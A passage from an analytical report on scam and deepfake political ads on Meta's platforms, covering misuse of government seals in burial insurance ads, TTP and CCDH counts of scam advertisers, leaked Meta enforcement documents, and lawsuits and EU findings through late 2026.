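Three years earlier, Meta had described a large case of this kind in Jessica Romero's *Combating E-Commerce Scams and Account Takeover Attacks* (2021), which announced a lawsuit against four people in Vietnam who had created an app called "Ad Manager for Facebook". Employees of advertising agencies installed the app and entered their login details, and the group used their accounts to run more than $36 million worth of unauthorised ads, some of which promoted scams. Automated systems can mistake spending from a hijacked agency account for the agency's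 ordinary business, at least at first.

Franklin also called scam advertising "a highly adversarial space" and said Meta had taken legal action against several operators. The lawsuits Romero announced were against the Vietnamese group and a California company that advertised clothes, watches and toys, then sent customers inferior goods or nothing. Neither announcement named any of the eight networks, nor did Meta (2026) when it announced further lawsuits in February 2026 against advertisers in Brazil, China and Vietnam.

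One part of the 2026 announcement is relevant to Allen's criticism. Meta said it had sent cease-and-desist letters to eight former business partners, some of whom rented out access to trusted accounts or sold services that supposedly restored banned ones. Dan Wang told Forbes that clients paid to use his ad accounts. If Meta can make such accounts harder to get, whoever is using a page will lose more when Meta closes it.

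After Meta removed a substantial portion of the pages the reporters had identified, four of the networks ran more than 5,000 ads in October 2024. Patriot Democracy activated an average of two pages a day in the first half of that month, or about 30 in total. TTP counted 54 pages in the network still active in the week it published.

Five thousand ads is a lot for networks that had just lost many of their pages. Patriot Democracy had averaged fewer than 2,000 a month over nearly five years. The presidential election was weeks away, which probably increased demand for Trump merchandise, and nobody can know how many ads the networks would have run without the removals. But the results fit Allen's view better than Meta's assurance that it had dealt with the remaining pages. Even if Meta acted against every page on the reporters' list, the operators could still open new ones.

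### Burial insurance ads with government seals

State and county officials had more success against some of the ads, but only within their own territory. In January 2023, consumers complained to the Alaska Division of Insurance about Facebook ads that used the state seal and sometimes a photograph of the governor. The ads falsely claimed that Alaska had approved new funeral programmes worth $25,000 or more. People who responded by filling in a form often got a call from someone selling life insurance.

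Alex Romero, Alaska's chief insurance investigator, searched the Ad Library and found hundreds of deceptive ads with state seals. He warned investigators in other states on a conference call. Around the same time, a local news outlet sent Ventura County, California, examples of burial insurance ads that used the county's seal. The county counsel, Tiffany North, then began an inquiry.

When the two officials got in touch, they found that both sets of ads led to the same person, Abel Medina, a lead-generation marketer and insurance broker. According to public records that ProPublica reviewed, Medina owns companies including Heartwork Global and Kontrol LLC. Alex Romero said his research showed that Kontrol was a key source of Facebook ads with state seals and pictures of governors. Medina did not respond to ProPublica's phone messages or detailed list of questions.

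Two more companies, Final Expense Authority and American Benefits & Services, ran similar ads on some of the same pages, and their websites had text nearly identical to Heartwork Global's. Corporate records list a former insurance broker as the owner of Final Expense Authority. She told ProPublica that Medina had registered it in her name without her permission and had used both companies to run ads on Meta. American Benefits & Services does not publicly list an owner. The shared pages and wording are good evidence that the four companies were connected, but the claim that Medina controlled these two depends mainly on her account.

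Together, the companies had at least 40 Facebook pages, which spent $2.1 million on more than 21,000 election and social issues ads. Burial cover was one of several subjects. Some pages used deepfake audio of Biden to make false claims about subsidies. Others advertised car insurance with non-existent "Biden Gas Relief Checks" and a picture of a US Treasury cheque, or claimed that "the State" had approved a new plan to protect people's mortgages.

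Medina's LinkedIn profile links to Scale Kontrol, a website that offers to teach clients how to find customers through Facebook ads. The site advertises "work arounds" to prevent Facebook from flagging, banning or restricting them.

In March 2023, North sent Final Expense Authority a cease-and-desist letter that called its use of the county seal "unauthorized and unlawful". The California Business and Professions Code's *Section 17533.6* (2023) prohibits private companies from using a seal or emblem in a way that implies government approval of a product, including a financial one. In April, Alex Romero wrote to Medina, the former broker and three of the companies. His letter cited five criminal and civil statutes that Alaska believed they had violated, and demanded that they stop using the seal and the governor's image.

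Both officials told ProPublica that the ads with their seals stopped soon afterwards. Neither had contacted Meta. The letters probably worked because the officials knew whom to threaten with legal consequences, and the companies could easily comply by no longer advertising in one state and one county. Nobody could have sent such a letter to the owner of Patriot Democracy, because its disclaimers named organisations that did not exist.

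The companies continued their other advertising, and ten of their pages ran ads in the three months before ProPublica published its investigation, well over a year after the letters. Meta had removed about half of the companies' pages before the reporters contacted it, and removed all the active ones after receiving the reporters' list. It declined to say whether it had done anything else. In early October 2024, an American Benefits & Services ad was still offering homeowners $100,000 through "new home owners benefits programs".

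California revoked Medina's insurance licence in January 2024. A lawyer for the state's insurance department cited the use of the Alaska and Ventura County seals, among other alleged violations. Medina still held an active licence in Texas when ProPublica published, so a licence check like Google's might not have excluded him even if it had covered burial insurance.

The district attorney's office in Monterey County, California, was also investigating Final Expense Authority over the use of the county's seal. Unlike the officials in Alaska and Ventura County, the office had reported the ads to Meta, in February 2024. Its chief deputy, Emily Hickok, confirmed the investigation in October but declined to discuss it further. It is unclear whether the investigation led to charges.

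## 2025 and 2026: new counts, leaked Meta documents and lawsuits

In the summer of 2025, pages whose disclaimers matched Patriot Democracy's were running deepfakes that advertised government payments. The Tech Transparency Project (TTP) had published the details of those disclaimers in October 2024, so Meta could have searched for them. TTP found the pattern again in its October 2025 study of political ads, *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads*.

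### A second count, starting with the biggest spenders

The 2024 investigation had found its networks with keywords. This time TTP started with Meta's lists of the advertisers that had spent the most on election and social issues ads over one, seven, 30 and 90 days, all ending on 1 July 2025. The researchers examined the first 15 pages of each list, and classed an advertiser as a scammer if it met at least two of five criteria:

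- Its ads offered government benefits that fact-checkers or news reports had identified as fake.
- Its ads used tactics that the Federal Trade Commission lists as signs of a scam, such as pressure to act at once.
- Several people had complained on the Better Business Bureau's website that it had scammed them.
- Its ads had characteristics of the network TTP and ProPublica had identified in 2024.
- Meta had removed some of its ads under the policy on "unacceptable business practices".

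The 63 advertisers that qualified had run more than 150,000 political ads. They had spent $49 million over their whole time on Meta's platforms, not just in 2025. Some of them may belong to the 2024 network, so the $49 million may include part of the $25 million from the earlier investigation, and the two sums can't be added together.

At least 45 of the advertisers together spent over $18 million between 3 April and 1 July 2025, almost three-quarters of what the eight networks had spent in total by October 2024. The two samples are too different to show that scam advertising had grown, but it clearly continued after the election.

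The 63 did varying degrees of harm. Some promised money that did not exist. Others sold real products with unexpected subscriptions, like the Trump merchandise sellers of 2024. One of these, "End The Wokeness", was the biggest political spender on Meta's platforms in the 30 days to 1 July, at $815,264. The company behind it told many people who complained that it had refunded or cancelled their subscriptions. A 76-year-old customer of a similar seller, "I Love My Freedom", wanted a refund of $443.84 for 14 months of charges and said the company would refund only one month.

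Meta had removed ads from all 63 advertisers within the previous 12 months, yet 30 were still advertising on 30 September 2025. Removed ads were one of TTP's criteria, so it is unsurprising that so many advertisers had them, but the removals mean that Meta kept selling ads to advertisers it had already caught breaking its rules. Six accounts spent more than $1 million each before Meta's archive marked them as disabled or deleted.

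One page, "Senior Health Daily USA", ran 59 identical ads for a Medicare "spending card". Meta removed more than three-quarters of them, but a new batch appeared in August. The ads led to a chatbot called "Emily from Benefit Journal", which told TTP's researchers that they qualified no matter how they answered its questions. A website in the 2024 investigation had used a chatbot called "Emily from Health Benefits" for the same purpose. The two sites may have had the same operator, or may just have used the same software.

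The new study also contains better evidence about deepfakes aimed at older people. In April and May 2025, a page called "Relief Eligibility Center" ran a video of Trump promising "$5,000 per American". The footage matched his 2 April speech in the White House Rose Garden, but TTP checked the transcript and found that he had not said those words. The advertiser had aimed the ad at people over 65 in more than 20 states. Meta's rules required the advertiser to disclose the digital alteration, but TTP found no sign that it had.

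TTP writes that this ad reached an estimated audience of over 1 million, which is probably too high. The advertiser spent at most $3,000, enough for about 100,000 impressions at the average cost per impression in the 2024 networks. The 1 million figure is more likely the Ad Library's estimate of how many people fit the ad's targeting.

As in 2024, some operators used politicians from both parties to promote the same offer. "Get Covered Today" advertised one link with deepfakes of Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Its disclaimers matched those of the 2024 network. So did the disclaimers of "Asking America", which used deepfakes of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Elizabeth Warren.

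### Who saw the Medicare ads

In May 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies harmful content on social media, published *Scambook*, a report on Medicare scams. According to Kurt Knutsson, who covered it for Fox News, CCDH analysed more than 90,000 ads from the Ad Library and identified the 30 Medicare scammers who had spent the most. Those 30 had run 42,984 of the ads.

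CCDH counted an ad as a scam if it promoted supposed extra benefits to people on Medicare and used deceptive tactics. These tactics included AI-generated endorsements by politicians and celebrities, invented deadlines and false government branding, so not all of the 42,984 ads are deepfakes.

The 30 advertisers received 215 million impressions between 12 March 2025 and 11 March 2026. CCDH estimates that they paid Meta $14.3 million in all, including $12.4 million during that year.

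CCDH also reported that people over 65 accounted for 73% of the impressions, or 185 million. These figures almost certainly cover all the years on record, because 73% of the one-year total of 215 million is only 157 million. That year's impressions were nearly six times those of all previous years combined, which implies around 250 million in total, and 73% of that is close to 185 million.

The figures support Jeff Allen's view that the victims were mainly older people, at least for Medicare ads. But Medicare offers are likely to reach mostly people over 65 anyway, and the figures don't cover who saw the ads for Trump coins or health subsidies. They also count how many times the ads were shown, not how many people saw them. The United States has roughly 60 million people over 65, so 185 million impressions average about three per person, and some people probably saw dozens.

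CCDH found the same problem with duplicates that TTP had described in 2024. Of 86 ads with identical content, Meta rejected 48 and let 38 run. The ads that Meta removed had already received 72 million impressions. In October 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Grandma got her gun* described ads that used similar methods to offer fake permits to carry a concealed gun. These ads reached millions of people and often used AI-generated material to target older people and veterans.

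### Inside Meta's decisions

Internal documents partly explain why Meta kept selling ads to advertisers it had already caught. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters began reporting on them in November 2025, in a series that won a Pulitzer Prize and is available in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The documents concern scam ads of all kinds worldwide, and Reuters does not connect them with any of the eight networks.

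According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if its automated systems estimate at least a 95% probability of fraud. This high threshold protects honest businesses, because if the estimates are accurate, no more than one in 20 bans will be a mistake. But it also allows advertisers with a 90% probability of fraud to stay, although nine out of ten of them are scammers.

The rules on repeated violations were lenient too. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, and some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. This fits what the researchers saw from outside in 2024 and 2025, when Meta often removed individual ads but left the pages that ran them open. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams".

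In 2024 Meta began charging likely scammers who fell below its threshold for a ban more in its ad auctions, through what it called "penalty bids". The penalty is weakest against the most persuasive scams. The invented operator who pays $8 in advertising for each completed form and sells it for $12 would lose the entire $4 profit if the penalty raised the advertising cost by half. An operator whose deepfake is persuasive enough to halve the advertising cost to $4 would pay $6 after the same penalty and still earn $6 per form.

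Meta also earns more from each scam ad it does show. Stone said the purpose was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests scam reports fell and overall ad revenue fell slightly. These results suggest that the policy reduced some fraud and was not simply a way to make money from it, but they don't show that it worked better than a ban.

The Medicare scammers in CCDH's study paid about $58 per thousand impressions, twice what the 2024 networks paid on average. Possible reasons include penalty bids, competition for older viewers, and differences in how the two investigations estimated impressions.

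According to another document, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would lose Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Revenue lost from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake counted toward the limit. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The manager in charge had written, "We have specific revenue guardrails", which sounds more like a limit than a forecast. However, the reporting does not describe a case in which the team had to stop because it had reached 0.15%.

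Neither penalty bids nor the revenue limit can explain much of what happened before October 2024. Meta introduced the penalties late in the networks' existence, and the document on the limit dates from the following February. Even if a similar limit had applied earlier, the team could still have acted against these advertisers, because the eight networks' spending over several years was less than a fifth of the revenue the team could give up in six months. But the team would also have had much larger scams to deal with. Reuters reported that four campaigns Meta removed in 2025 had brought in $67 million a month.

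The most widely repeated number from the documents is an estimate that 10.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and prohibited medical products. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", said that it had counted many legitimate ads, and declined to provide a corrected figure. Meta's executives nevertheless used 10.1% as the starting point for their targets of reducing the share to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026. The documents also estimate that Meta took in about $7 billion a year from a narrower category, "higher risk" scam ads, which showed clear signs of fraud. None of these figures is an estimate of revenue from deepfakes or political ads.

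One of the leaked documents also compares Meta with Google. In April 2025, Meta staff reviewed online communities where fraudsters discuss their work, and concluded that "It is easier to advertise scams on Meta platforms than Google." The document gives no reason for the difference, and the conclusion is based on what fraudsters tell each other, not on a measurement of fraud. Still, it would be surprising for a company to write this about itself if it weren't true, and the conclusion makes it more plausible that Google's stricter checks had some effect.

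### Rented accounts and advertiser verification

In December 2025 Horwitz described how he had tested the trade in ad accounts. He set up a flimsy website for an invented cryptocurrency business and told agencies that he wanted to run banned ads. Intermediaries charged him $30 or less per account, paid in cryptocurrency, for access to accounts that belonged to some of Meta's leading Chinese advertising partners. His ads offered a 10% weekly return on investment. They ran for a week in November and appeared in the feeds of more than 20,000 people.

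When Meta's systems flagged an ad from one of its top Chinese agencies, the company also left the ad up until a human reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. According to an internal document, the delay was long enough for scammers to achieve "massive impressions".

It is unknown whether any of the eight networks used such accounts. But the test shows that advertising through someone else's account, as Dan Wang's clients did, was still easy in late 2025. Stone said Meta's policy bars its Chinese partners from working with agencies abroad, and that the company would investigate. Meta also took down its public directory of approved agencies and began reviewing the programme.

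Meta has since said that it is expanding advertiser verification, which checks advertisers' identities before their ads run. According to Knutsson, Meta has also prohibited US ads for financial services from linking to messaging services. Verification would make it harder to advertise under an invented name such as "Klotz Policy Group", but it would do less to prevent the use of rented or stolen accounts unless Meta also checks who controls them after approval.

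Meta mainly cites the number of ads it removes as evidence of progress. In November 2025 Stone said that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far that year, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months. In response to CCDH, Meta said it had removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

These figures are compatible with the outside researchers' findings. An ad that Meta removes before anyone reports it may already have received thousands of impressions. The fall in reports is more encouraging, but people may also stop reporting if they think it is useless. According to a 2023 document, Meta had ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of users' valid reports about fraudulent messages. The number of ads Meta removes doesn't show what share of scam ads it catches unless the number it misses is also known.

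### The lawsuits and Section 230

After the first Reuters article, two US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, to look into Meta's revenue from scams. Lawsuits followed, including one in December 2025 in which the US Virgin Islands accused Meta of deliberately profiting from scam ads and failing to protect children. The complaint repeatedly cites the Reuters article, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta is sued by U.S. Virgin Islands over ads for scams* (2025).

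Santa Clara County in California sued Meta on 11 May 2026. *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta's Role* (2026), an announcement from Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann, one of the county's outside law firms, gives the same figures Reuters had published, an estimated $7 billion in annual revenue and 15 billion scam ads a day.

On 22 October 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam ads. It filed the case in Providence County Superior Court under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, lists false offers of Medicare and Social Security benefits among the ads at issue, so the case covers some of the same deceptions as the 2024 investigation. The document also cites Reuters. There is no good evidence that ProPublica's reporting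 prompted any of the three suits.

Horwitz and Paul (2026) reported in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* that Meta called the Rhode Island suit "unfounded" and said it would fight it. Stone said the attorney general had refused to discuss how Meta protects the state's residents, and that the lawsuit ignored "the full range of actions we take to combat scams".

Section 230, a US law from 1996, is an important obstacle for cases of this kind. It generally prevents courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of content that someone else provided. If a scammer uploads a fake video of Trump, Meta is usually not liable for the lie, although the scammer is. The law does not protect a platform from liability for content that it helped create or develop.

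Much therefore depends on how a court describes Meta's part in an ad. Rhode Island alleges that Meta "helped create, refine, and distribute" fraudulent ads by providing design assistance, targeting and systems that found the people most likely to respond. In Horwitz's test, for example, Meta's software offered to improve his fake investment ads with AI. Platforms can reply that they offer the same tools to every advertiser, and that the advertiser alone decides what to promise. This defence seems stronger for targeting than for software that rewrites an ad.

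Rhode Island also argues that Meta misled the public about its efforts against scams. That claim concerns Meta's own statements, so Section 230 is less of an obstacle to it. The Consumer Federation of America, a non-profit that has also sued Meta over scam ads, disputed the company's Section 230 defence in July 2026, arguing that the law does not give Meta "sweeping immunity", according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026).

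The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services pose and take reasonable measures to reduce them, regardless of who created an ad. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta had probably failed to do either for scam ads. The Commission's examples include AI-generated or manipulated content in which public figures seem to have profited from an investment. It also said Meta had not done enough to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam ads, or to give users adequate ways to report them.

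The Commission wants Meta to establish who is behind its ads, for instance by verifying advertisers. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). The company can now examine the evidence and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.
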